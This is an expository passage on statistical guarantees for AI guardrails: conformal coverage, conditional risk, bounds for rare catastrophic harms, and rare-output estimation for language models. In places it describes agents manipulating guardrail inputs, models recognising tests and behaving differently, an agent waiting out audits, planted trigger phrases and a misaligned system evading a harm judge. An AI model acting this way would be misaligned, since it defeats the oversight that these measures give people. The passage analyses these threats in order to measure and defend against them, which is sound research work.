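Reweighting can't restore coverage under this attack because the questions are the same as before, so every likelihood ratio is 1, and the attacker can change the conversation after seeing any correction. Calibrating on conversations like the attacker's restored 90% coverage, but the system then acted alone on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% without an attack. One of the four models, Gemma-2-9B, kept its overall coverage under its own threshold.

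Hu and Su studied quiz questions, so the effect on a guardrail could be much larger or smaller. But a guardrail built from a language model is vulnerable in the same way if it reads the agent's explanation or messages from other agents. The agent could then change a payment's risk score without changing the payment.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which is Bengio's objection to ordinary testing. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked the test as more test-like with a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The total variation distance between the two kinds of transcript must therefore be at least 0.42 by the model's figure and 0.6 by the human one, because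 nobody could sort samples from more similar distributions that well. With a distance of 0.42, a measured risk of zero on the tests is compatible with a risk of 42% in real use.

A model may recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would in deployment. We can't determine this from the calibration cases, because they show only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

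The company can avoid part of the problem by reviewing the agent's normal work instead of testing it. If it picks actions for review at random after the agent has taken them, the reviewed and unreviewed actions are exchangeable, and the agent can't know in advance which ones reviewers will see. The resulting bound covers only the period sampled. An agent waiting for an opportunity that has not yet come up would pass the audit, since none of its past actions would be harmful.

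## Does an average guarantee cover the action about to be taken?

If the company's agent, users and tools all stay the same, tomorrow's actions are exchangeable with the reviewed ones, and the 1% limit from conformal risk control holds. But this limit is an average over every context in which the agent acts, and a customer usually cares about only one of them.

A guardrail can meet a 1% target for average risk while customers with out-of-date records face a 90% risk. Suppose 1% of the customer records an agent works from are out of date, and every action based on one of them sends money or data to the wrong person. These actions look normal, so the guardrail approves 90% of them, though it blocks every other harmful action. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%, which meets the target. The guardrail also passes the calibration test. Of the 1,000 calibration actions, 50 are harmful, and about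 ten of those come from out-of-date records. The guardrail approves nine, the most that the test allows.

The theorem does not restrict where the permitted 1% of harm falls, and the algorithm tends to concentrate it in the actions the guardrail is worst at recognising. The algorithm picks the least strict threshold that passes, so the harmful actions that get through are the ones with the lowest risk scores. An agent or attacker that looked for stale records would also raise average harm, but the customer's 90% doesn't depend on that.

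Conformal prediction guarantees marginal coverage, an average over contexts. Conditional coverage requires the prediction set $C(X_{n+1})$ to contain the outcome $Y_{n+1}$ with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ in each context $x$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid X_{n+1} = x\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for almost every } x.$$

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Her intervals could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if such patients are rare enough. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) points out that intervals for how strongly candidate drugs bind to their target can have the right coverage overall but be too narrow for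 the most promising compounds, which are the ones a drug company would go on to test.

The same gap appears with language models. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, sample several answers to a question and keep a subset that contains a right answer with a chosen probability. For some questions, none of the sampled answers is right, so no subset can contain a right answer. The guarantee averages over questions, so it can still hold if such questions are rare, even though coverage on them is zero.

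### Why no method can cover every context

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that a distribution-free method can't have useful conditional coverage. If its intervals have conditional coverage for every possible distribution, their expected length is infinite at almost every context that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

To see the idea of the proof, suppose a guardrail calibrated on $n$ reviewed actions keeps the risk at or below 1% in every context, for any distribution.

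1. Divide the possible contexts into a huge number $m$ of cells, each with probability $1/m$, and pick one cell.
2. Imagine a second world that differs from the real one only in that every action in this cell is harmful. The guarantee applies there too, so in that world the guardrail approves an action in the cell with a probability of at most 1%.
3. The probability that any of the $n$ reviewed actions fell in the cell is at most $n/m$. If none did, the company has the same calibration data in both worlds, and the guardrail makes the same decisions. So in the real world it approves an action in the cell with a probability of at most $1\% + n/m$.
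4. The number of cells can be as large as we like, and the argument works for every cell. In practically every context, the guardrail therefore approves at most 1% of actions, even if the agent has never done any harm.

A guardrail that ignored the data and approved one action in a hundred at random would do just as well. For prediction intervals, the second world is one where the outcome in the cell always equals some value $y$. The interval must then contain $y$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This holds for every $y$, so the interval's expected length is infinite.

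If the guardrail's only input were which of five kinds of action was proposed, the company could collect enough cases of each kind. But a guardrail that takes long texts as input rarely receives the same one twice. It is reasonable to assume that similar actions usually carry similar risks. Statisticians who make this assumption can get conditional coverage as the data grow, but the guarantee is then no longer distribution-free.

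### Every group above a certain size

A natural compromise is to require coverage only for groups of contexts with a total probability of at least $\delta$. A crude way to get this is to keep the marginal miss rate at or below $\alpha\delta$. Even if every miss then fell in a single group of probability $\delta$, the miss rate in that group would be at most $\alpha$. To limit risk to 1% in every group that makes up at least 1% of actions, the company needs an overall risk of at most 0.01%, which is about the lowest target that its log of 10,000 actions can support.

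Barber and colleagues prove a limit on distribution-free methods when no context has a positive probability of recurring exactly. To guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, such a method must produce intervals about as wide as those with 99.5% marginal coverage. If the errors follow a normal distribution, these intervals are 43% wider than those with 95% marginal coverage.

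In the proof, any collection of contexts can be a group. In a large finite pool of cases with no repeated contexts, one such group is exactly the contexts that happened to have extreme outcomes. Sampling a few cases from this pool is practically the same as sampling from the original distribution, so no method can tell from the data whether such a group exists. The method must therefore cover the most extreme 10% of outcomes 95% of the time, which requires very wide intervals.

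### Groups chosen in advance

If the company names the groups beforehand, it can get the usual guarantee within each one. The simplest method is Mondrian conformal prediction, which calibrates each group separately. If the company knows which records are old, it can set a separate threshold for actions on those records. A log of 10,000 actions contains about 100 such actions, which is enough for a 1% target if the guardrail approves none of the harmful ones. All actions in this group are harmful, so the guardrail correctly ends up blocking nearly all of them.

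The drawback affects small groups, as with the credentials in Rahman and colleagues' data, even if the groups are harmless. If refunds also make up 1% of actions and are never harmful, 1,000 randomly chosen actions include about ten refunds. That is too few for a 1% target, so the guardrail blocks every refund. Reviewers would have to check about 9,900 random actions to find the 99 refunds they need, but they can pick out 99 refunds directly if they know what to look for.

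A group can also consist of cases with a particular outcome. Zhou and colleagues call coverage within such a group class-conditional coverage. The guardrail currently approves 18% of harmful actions, and the company could limit that share by calibrating on the 50 harmful actions alone. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail could approve up to four of the 50.

Mondrian groups can't overlap, so refunds on old records need a group of their own. Barber and colleagues handle overlapping groups by using the widest interval that any of the case's groups requires. How well this works depends on how rich the collection of groups is, which they measure by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the groups can split in every possible way. Suppose a company represents each action as a list of 4,096 numbers and wants a guarantee for every ball of similar actions. These balls have a VC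 dimension of 4,097. With 2,047 or fewer reviewed actions, no guarantee that holds for all exchangeable data can improve on the crude method. Barber and colleagues show that their method does well under a condition that includes an unspecified constant. If that constant is about 1, meeting the condition for groups that contain 1% of actions would take over a hundred million reviewed actions.

Gibbs and colleagues start from the fact that conditional coverage is equivalent to marginal coverage under every shift in the mix of contexts. Their method guarantees coverage under all shifts in a chosen class, whereas Tibshirani and colleagues' weighting corrects for one known shift. The class can include shifts that multiply the probability of every old-record action by the same factor, so guarantees for groups are a special case, and the groups may overlap.

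The method replaces the single threshold with a function of the context, such as a sum of adjustments for the groups the case belongs to. It fits the function by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen quantile instead of an average. Because the new case's score is unknown, the method tries each possible outcome in turn. It adds the case to the data with that outcome's score, refits the function, and includes the outcome in the prediction set if its score falls below the fitted threshold. At the best fit, the miss rate in the data is $\alpha$ under every shift in the class. Because the fit treats the new case like all the others, exchangeability implies that the new case is also missed at rate $\alpha$ under each of these shifts.

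Coverage in each group is then at least $1-\alpha$, and if the scores have a continuous distribution it is at most

$$1-\alpha + \frac{\text{number of groups}}{(n+1) \times \text{the group's share of cases}}.$$

With ten groups, 10,000 cases and a 90% target, the upper limit on coverage for a group with a 1% share is 100%, so the method may produce uselessly large sets for that group. With 100,000 cases, the limit is 91%. If the class of shifts has as many dimensions as there are cases, every set contains every outcome. For such large classes, Gibbs and colleagues penalise complicated threshold functions. Coverage is then no longer exact for every shift, but the method can estimate the shortfall.

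All these remedies depend on someone thinking of the right groups. A company that had never considered old records would have no reason to calibrate on them separately.

### The second average

Most of these guarantees also average over calibration sets, and the true coverage varies from one set to another. For split conformal prediction, the distribution of the true coverage is known exactly if the cases are independent and the scores continuous. For each of the $n$ calibration scores, consider the share of all cases with a lower score. These shares are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, so the true coverage is the $k$-th smallest share, which follows a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$.

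In the computing-bill example, with 99 finished tasks and a 90% target, $k$ is 90. Across calibration sets, coverage averages 90% with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and it is below about 85% for one set in twenty. The risk of the company's guardrail, calibrated on 1,000 actions, follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 991. For one calibration set in twenty, the risk is above about 1.6% instead of the promised 1%.

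An unlucky calibration set can make a guardrail's threshold too high. Suppose harmful actions that come from stale records have lower risk scores than all other harmful actions. A calibration set of 1,000 actions should contain about ten of these stale-record actions, but it has a 3% chance of containing four or fewer. If it contains four, the test still allows nine approved harmful actions, so the threshold rises until five harmful actions from other contexts are approved too. In use, the guardrail then approves practically all the harmful actions from stale records and about 15% of the others, so the true risk is about 1.6%. The company can't tell from its data that the calibration set had too few stale-record actions.

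The company can protect itself by requiring 95% confidence over calibration sets, which lowers the limit from nine approved harmful actions to four. But the guarantee still averages over new cases, as *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes of such methods.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesian statisticians object to averaging over calibration sets. The company has one calibration set and knows what is in it, so they argue that other sets it might have drawn should not affect its conclusion. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the example of an astronaut about to leave for Mars. The astronaut would take little comfort from a confidence statement about the average life of an imaginary population of similar spacecraft, and would want to know the probability that his own will keep working.

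Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, reformulate conformal methods to address this objection. Quadrature estimates an integral numerically, and the Bayesian version puts a prior on the unknown function being integrated. Here that function gives the loss at each quantile, from lowest to highest, and its integral is the expected loss. The company has observed $n$ calibration losses but doesn't know which quantiles they correspond to.

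Snell and Griffiths assume the worst about the curve between the known points, so that it jumps at once to the next observed loss, and to the maximum $B$ after the last. The area is then at most

$$L^+ = U_1 \ell_{(1)} + \dots + U_n \ell_{(n)} + U_{n+1} B,$$

where $\ell_{(1)}, \dots, \ell_{(n)}$ are the losses in increasing order and the $U_i$ are the widths of the gaps between their quantiles. For independent cases the widths follow a known distribution, the uniform distribution over all ways of dividing 1 into $n+1$ parts. The mean of $L^+$ is $(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_n + B)/(n+1)$, which is exactly the quantity that conformal risk control compares with its target. Conformal risk control therefore uses only the mean of a whole distribution. Snell and Griffiths instead choose the least strict setting at which $L^+$ is below the target with 95% probability.

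The comparison of the rules used photographs that contain several objects, and the loss was the share of objects missed. It covered 10,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each.

| Rule | Splits with risk above the target | Average labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets, using Hoeffding's inequality | 0.0% | 3.57 |
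| Bayesian quadrature at 95% | 5.11% | 3.04 |

The Bayesian rule gave much smaller sets than the frequentist rule with 95% confidence, probably in part because of Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when losses vary little. In a simulation with only ten calibration cases, the Bayesian rule was very cautious, exceeding the target in 0.11% of trials when 5% was allowed. Conformal risk control exceeded it in 20.92%.

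For a yes-or-no loss, the two rules give the same threshold. If the guardrail approved $k$ harmful actions, $L^+$ is the total width of $k+1$ gaps, and its 95% point is the Clopper-Pearson upper bound. Either rule lets the company approve four harmful calibration actions, so the objection changes only what the company can say about its threshold.

Snell and Griffiths's method also assumes that the distribution of the gap widths, which describes them before anyone has seen the losses, still applies afterwards. They describe the result as valid for any prior consistent with the data, but a person with firm beliefs about the agent's harm rate would revise that distribution after seeing the losses. After a clean record of 10,000 actions, their rule gives a 95% bound of 0.0003 on the harm rate. From the same record, the colleague with a prior centred on 1% would give only about a 0.2% probability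 to a harm rate below that bound.

A frequentist can reply that posteriors in general rely on many assumptions that nobody can verify. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* makes this argument about Bayesian predictors and suggests using them inside a conformal method, with the posterior density as the score and a threshold set from calibration data. Coverage then holds even if the model is wrong. If the model is right and some technical conditions hold, the prediction sets are also the best, in the Bayesian sense, among all sets with that coverage. This seems a good approach, although the coverage it guarantees is marginal.

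Snell and Griffiths condition on the calibration data but not on the context, so their guarantee would still give Jaynes's astronaut an average over spacecraft. If the limit is four approved harmful actions in the calibration data, all four could be among the ten actions on stale records, and a customer with a stale record would then face a risk of about 40%. A bound for one context needs an assumption that links contexts, such as the prior in Bengio and colleagues' harm bound.

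### Acting on a coverage set

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) recommend a max-min rule for a decision-maker who knows only that her prediction sets have marginal coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below one half. She should choose the action with the best worst-case utility over the outcomes in the set. They prove that no other rule does better against the least favourable distribution consistent with that coverage. Under this rule, the company would pay an invoice if the set contains only "genuine" and ask first if it also contains "fraudulent".

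The proof applies to a decision-maker who maximises value at risk, the level of utility that she reaches with probability $1-\alpha$. This criterion ignores how bad the remaining cases are. Suppose paying a genuine invoice is worth 50 dollars, paying a fraudulent one costs 10,000, and one invoice in a hundred is fraudulent. Paying loses about 50 dollars on average, but if the set contains only "genuine", the rule is to pay, even if fraud cost a million. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead uses the expected loss under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage. The cost of fraud then matters, because such a distribution can assign the uncovered 1% probability to fraud.

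Kiyani and colleagues also derive the best prediction sets for a risk-averse decision-maker. Because the guarantee is an average, their solution can distribute coverage unevenly over contexts to maximise the average utility it certifies, and it gives up coverage where keeping it would lower that utility most. Suppose this time that half of the actions on stale records are harmful and that no others are. A harmless action has utility 1, a harmful one 0, and declining to act 0.2. With a 1% limit on misses, the best policy acts on every stale record and certifies a utility of 1. Half of its actions on those records are harmful, but they make up only 0.5% of all cases. Kiyani and colleagues note that their theory extends to guarantees for named groups. A separate 99% requirement for stale records would make the policy decline to act on them.

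All of this assumes that the decision-maker's action doesn't affect the outcome. That assumption often fails for agents. For example, whether a customer's account is overdrawn may depend on whether the agent pays the invoice. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) drops the assumption. It builds a separate prediction set for each possible action and requires coverage of the outcome that follows from the chosen action.

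*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) finds the coverage guarantee only indirectly relevant to a rational Bayesian decision-maker who knows how often each outcome occurred with each particular set. Suppose that 80% of the company's sets contain both "harmless" and "harmful" and are always right, while the other 20% contain only "harmless" and are right 95% of the time. Coverage is then 99%. For an action whose set contains only "harmless", she would put the risk at 5%, while a user who relied on the advertised coverage would put it at 1%.

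## Can coverage guarantees reach rare catastrophic harms?

The company has so far aimed for a risk of 1%, and its log could support 0.01% at best. Those risks may be acceptable for misdirected emails, but engineers demand far lower ones for harms that kill people. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in a passenger aircraft is about one per billion flight hours.

### How many harmless trials a low bound needs

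By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of harm per trial is at most $p$ takes about $3/p$ independent trials with no harms. For three values of $p$, the table gives this number, the number of trials needed if exactly one is harmful, and the time one reviewer would take to label the trials in the no-harm case at one a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Harm bound | Trials needed, none harmful | Trials needed, one harmful | Reviewing time |
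|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 25 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion | 25,000 years |

An agent is also likely to pass such a test only if its true harm rate is far below the bound $p$. If its rate is half the bound, it has only a 22% chance of getting through $3/p$ trials without a harm. To pass 95% of the time, it needs a rate nearly 60 times lower than the bound.

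Safety engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, about software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this on one computer would take 30 billion hours without failure, or 3.4 million years, and 10,000 computers would still need 340 years. Butler and Finelli also considered running several separately written versions of a program. Three versions that each fail once in a thousand flights would together reach one in a billion only if their failures were independent, which nobody can verify at such low rates. A company that multiplies the error rates of three guardrails also assumes that their failures are independent.

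Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires observing about a hundred deaths.

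These numbers are large but sometimes achievable. A fleet of 3,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in five months, though the guarantee would hold only if no software update changed the cars' behaviour in that time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day, so a large provider could collect three billion trials within days. The provider would need software to judge them all. If the software missed a tenth of all harms at random, the true bound would be about a tenth higher, but if it always missed one kind of harm, the trials would give no bound on that kind. Trials in public use would also expose people to the harm being measured.

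### Small risks over many actions

A risk of 0.0001 per action means an expected 100 harmful actions in a million. This expected number is the same whether or not the actions are independent, but dependence changes how the harms are spread across deployments. A deployment of a million actions could almost always cause about 100 harms, or it could have a 1% chance of an incident that causes 10,000 and otherwise cause none.

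Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It produces one harmful answer a day on average, and if the answers are independent, 63% of days have at least one. To keep the chance of any harm in a million answers below 1%, a company needs a bound of one in 100 million per answer, which requires 300 million harmless trials.

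Exchangeability by itself gives a limit for a whole deployment. Suppose the company has $n$ logged actions and will take $m$ more, all exchangeable. If any of the $n+m$ actions are harmful, the probability that every harmful one falls among the last $m$ is at most $m/(n+m)$. So the probability of a clean log followed by at least one harm in deployment is also at most $m/(n+m)$, which is the earlier limit of $1/(n+1)$ when $m$ is 1. For a log of 10,000 actions and a deployment of a million, this limit is 99%. Lowering it to 5% requires a log 19 times as long as the deployment.

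Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Under a prior that expresses near-ignorance of the failure rate, a system that has run for some time without failing has about a 50% chance of running for as long again. The exchangeability limit is also 50% when $m$ equals $n$. Both results imply that a failure-free record supports high confidence only about a future period much shorter than the record.

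### When one loss could be enormous

To meet a target $\alpha$, conformal risk control needs about $B/\alpha$ reviewed cases, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. If one action could cause 10 billion dollars of damage, the company's target of 50 dollars per action would require 200 million cases instead of 199. If the worst possible action would kill a million people and the company tolerates one expected death per million actions, it needs a trillion reviewed cases, even if none of them involved a death.

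The company could keep the old $B$ of 10,000 dollars and count every larger loss as 10,000 dollars. The theorem would still hold for the capped loss, but it would not bound the real loss.

A better option is to limit what the agent can do. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) lets the largest possible loss depend on how strict the setting is. Suppose the setting is a spending limit that the bank enforces, so no payment can lose more than the limit. With 1,000 reviewed payments, no losses among them and a target of 5 dollars per payment, any limit up to 5,005 dollars passes the test. The bound now depends on the bank's enforcement as well as on exchangeability. Enforcement is easier to check than a one-in-a-billion probability, but few catastrophes have a limit so easy to enforce.

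### Harms with no past cases

Some catastrophes have never happened and could happen only once, so their loss is zero on every calibration case at every threshold. The conformal test then reduces to whether $B/(n+1)$ is at most $\alpha$. If the calibration set is large enough to meet this condition, the algorithm chooses the loosest threshold and the guardrail approves everything. Otherwise, the guardrail blocks everything. Both results satisfy the theorem, but the guardrail's risk scores have no effect on either.

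A catastrophe that destroys a company would also destroy its log. Any company still able to compute the bound would therefore have a log with no such catastrophe, whatever its agent's harm rate was.

Counting a more frequent harm as a proxy for a catastrophe saves data only if there is some other way to learn how often that harm becomes a catastrophe. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a near miss, such as a large payment to the wrong account that someone reverses in time, and a company wants a bound of one in a billion on an irreversible payment to the wrong account. It would have to show that at most one near miss in 100,000 becomes a catastrophe. That takes 300,000 near misses without a catastrophe, and the company would need three billion actions to collect them, as many as it would need if it counted only catastrophes. It could instead stage near misses in a laboratory, for example. The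 company also has to assume that no catastrophe can happen without passing through a near miss.

A simulator can cheaply run billions of trials, and nobody is hurt when one ends in catastrophe. But the real risk can exceed the simulated risk by as much as the distance between the simulated and real distributions. For a bound of one in a billion, the simulated probability of catastrophe must match the real one to within about one in a billion. Checking this against real cases would again take an infeasible number of them, so the bound depends on assuming that the simulator models physics, software and people accurately enough.

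### Guarantees about the worst outcomes

An average loss can look acceptable even if the worst outcomes are terrible. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\beta$ is the average loss over the worst $1-\beta$ share of cases. For 10,000 actions and $\beta = 0.99$, it is the average loss over the 100 most costly actions. If all the losses fall on those 100 actions, an average loss of 50 dollars per action gives a CVaR of 5,000 dollars.

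*Conformal Risk Control* left open whether its method could control the CVaR, and Yeh and colleagues show that it can. They use a standard formula, in which $L$ is the loss and the minimum is over all numbers $t$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L - t,\, 0)]}{1-\beta} \right\}.$$

For any fixed $t$, the CVaR is therefore at most the expected value of a new loss, $t + \max(L-t, 0)/(1-\beta)$. This loss never rises as the guardrail tightens, so ordinary conformal risk control applies to it. The company has to choose $t$ without looking at the calibration cases, and Yeh and colleagues suggest using separate data to find a good value. They also train the model and the risk control together, and report that this performs better on average than calibrating after training, both in marking tumours on images and in running a battery for profit.

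The guarantee costs more data because the new loss has a higher maximum. If the calibration cases show no losses, the best choice of $t$ is 0, and the test needs

$$n + 1 \ge \frac{B}{\alpha(1-\beta)}.$$

If losses are capped at $B$ = 10,000 dollars, limiting the average of the worst 1% of losses to 50 dollars requires about 20,000 calibration cases, compared with 200 for limiting the overall average to 50 dollars. For the worst one in a million, it requires about 200 million. This tail average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR), and the worst 1% corresponds to level $\beta$ = 0.99. For a yes-or-no harm with a probability below $1-\beta$, the CVaR is the probability divided by $1-\beta$, so limiting it to 10% at level 0.99 is the same as limiting the probability to 0.1%. CVaR control is useful for moderately rare losses that vary in size. A catastrophe missing from the calibration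 cases affects the result only through $B$.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for controlling a wider class of risk measures for language models, the weighted averages of loss quantiles. For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and an automatic scorer rates their toxicity. The system may use any response that scores below a threshold, and it declines to answer if there is none. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses below the threshold. The method estimates the tail risk at each threshold and adds a margin based on the estimate's standard error. It then picks the loosest threshold for which this total is below the target both at that threshold and at every stricter one.

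They tested it on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts for calibration. An existing toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the automatic scorer. The tail risk on the held-out prompts stayed below targets of 0.15 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more closely the two scorers agreed, the fewer responses the system had to generate before one passed.

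The most extreme tail in these tests was the worst 10% of prompts, which is far more common than a rare catastrophe. Chen and colleagues describe their guarantees as finite-sample, but the theorem for their preferred version is asymptotic, so its confidence approaches 95% only as the calibration set grows. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution of losses, which excludes yes-or-no harms. If no harms had been observed, the estimate, its standard error and the bound would all be zero, which is the same failure as the textbook interval's.

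Two of the compared versions hold for finite samples. One treats a small share of cases as if they had the maximum loss. With 6,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that share is 1.75%, so the bound for the worst 1% of cases would equal the maximum loss and be vacuous. A bound below the maximum would need more than 18,000 prompts for the worst 1%, and about 1.8 trillion for the worst one in a million.

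*Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) presents a method for steering vehicles around obstacles while controlling a spectral risk measure. Such a measure averages the quantiles of the loss with weights that never fall as the losses get worse. The CVaR is the special case with equal weights in the tail and none elsewhere. Eom and Ersal rewrite the measure as an expected loss in which each case is weighted by its rank, then apply weighted conformal risk control, giving the unseen case the largest possible weight. For measures whose weights grow without limit towards the worst case, the method truncates these weights and compensates by lowering the target by an amount proportional to $B$.

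In simulations, the controller avoided obstacles more safely than a standard risk-aware one and needed less computing time. The guarantee looks less secure than the one for the CVaR. The weights depend on the true distribution of losses, which Eom and Ersal estimate from separate data, and only their simulations support that step. The weights also depend on the loss, while the weighted theorem they cite covers weights that depend on the prediction.

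### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Anyone with access to a language model can calculate the exact probability that it gives a particular answer to a particular prompt, which is not possible with aircraft or drivers. Several recent methods use this to estimate probabilities far too small to measure by plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined low-probability estimation as the task of estimating how likely a model is to produce a kind of output too rare to appear in a random sample, given a precisely specified distribution of inputs. They tested estimation methods on small models with one, two or four layers, using output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model, while each estimation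 method was limited to about 65,000 runs.

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the output common, then corrects for this by weighting each result. An input that is 1,000 times more probable under the new distribution than under the original one counts as a thousandth of a case. Activation extrapolation doesn't look for examples of the rare output. It fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the output. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, which turns 65,000 samples into about four billion artificial ones. Both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the better estimates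 of the two. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that methods that search for inputs producing a given token often find none for the rarest tokens, and so estimate their probability as zero. Extrapolation by recombining parts avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability, because uncorrelated parts need not be independent. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in deployment.

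Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with many simulated activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with slightly altered copies of the survivors, and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. The activations come from a fitted distribution, so the estimate depends on how well that distribution fits the extreme tail. On the same kind of small model, the new method was usually more accurate than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor of catastrophic risk would probably prefer an estimator with that tendency, but neither method provides a bound.

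Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers of larger models. They make harmful answers to a given request more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They then sample from this unsafe version and weight each answer by how much more or less probable it is under the original model. With 500 samples, they can estimate a harm probability of about 0.0001, or one harmful answer in 10,000. The estimates mostly agreed with those based on 10,000 samples from the original model.

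Their results also show that a single harmless answer proves little. Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 such requests when it produced only its most probable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and rewording the request can change it enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target model. For one request, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of harm from five in a trillion to 0.0015. For the same request, one rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimate from zero to 0.14.

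The method is unbiased, so its estimates are right on average over many repetitions. But any one estimate can be much too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give. The method also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could behave harmfully without the judge detecting it.

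### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Most of the risk from a deployed model often comes from a few of the many different queries it receives. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the query produces a given behaviour, and uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

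The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in large samples. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ exceeds. Under the assumed shape of the tail, its logarithm follows a power law,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-k},$$

and the method fits $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest test queries. Suppose $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the power law shrinks it by a third again for every further factor of ten. For a million queries, the forecast is $10^{-1.19}$, or about 6.5%. If $Q(1{,}000)$ had instead been one in 100,000, the forecast would be 0.13%. A tenfold difference in the test becomes a fiftyfold difference in the forecast.

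For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries that tried to get instructions out of the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. In a separate test with 100,000 system prompts, they used the method to forecast the highest probability that a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

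These are good forecasts of a quantity that did not appear in the test data, but they have no confidence level. A harm bound that was too low one time in three would be unacceptable. Most of the misuse forecasts used a proxy, the probability that the model writes one specific sentence of instructions. This is quick to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same instructions. Jones and colleagues made no forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times larger than the test, and they did not study distribution shift.

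Extrapolation also assumes that the power law continues beyond the data, so that rare failures are more extreme versions of common ones. Suppose one query in a million contains a phrase that always triggers harmful behaviour, perhaps because someone planted it in the training data. A test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the phrase, and the ten riskiest queries would show no sign of it. The forecast for a million queries would be 6.5%, when the true figure is close to 100%.

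### Proving that a harm is possible

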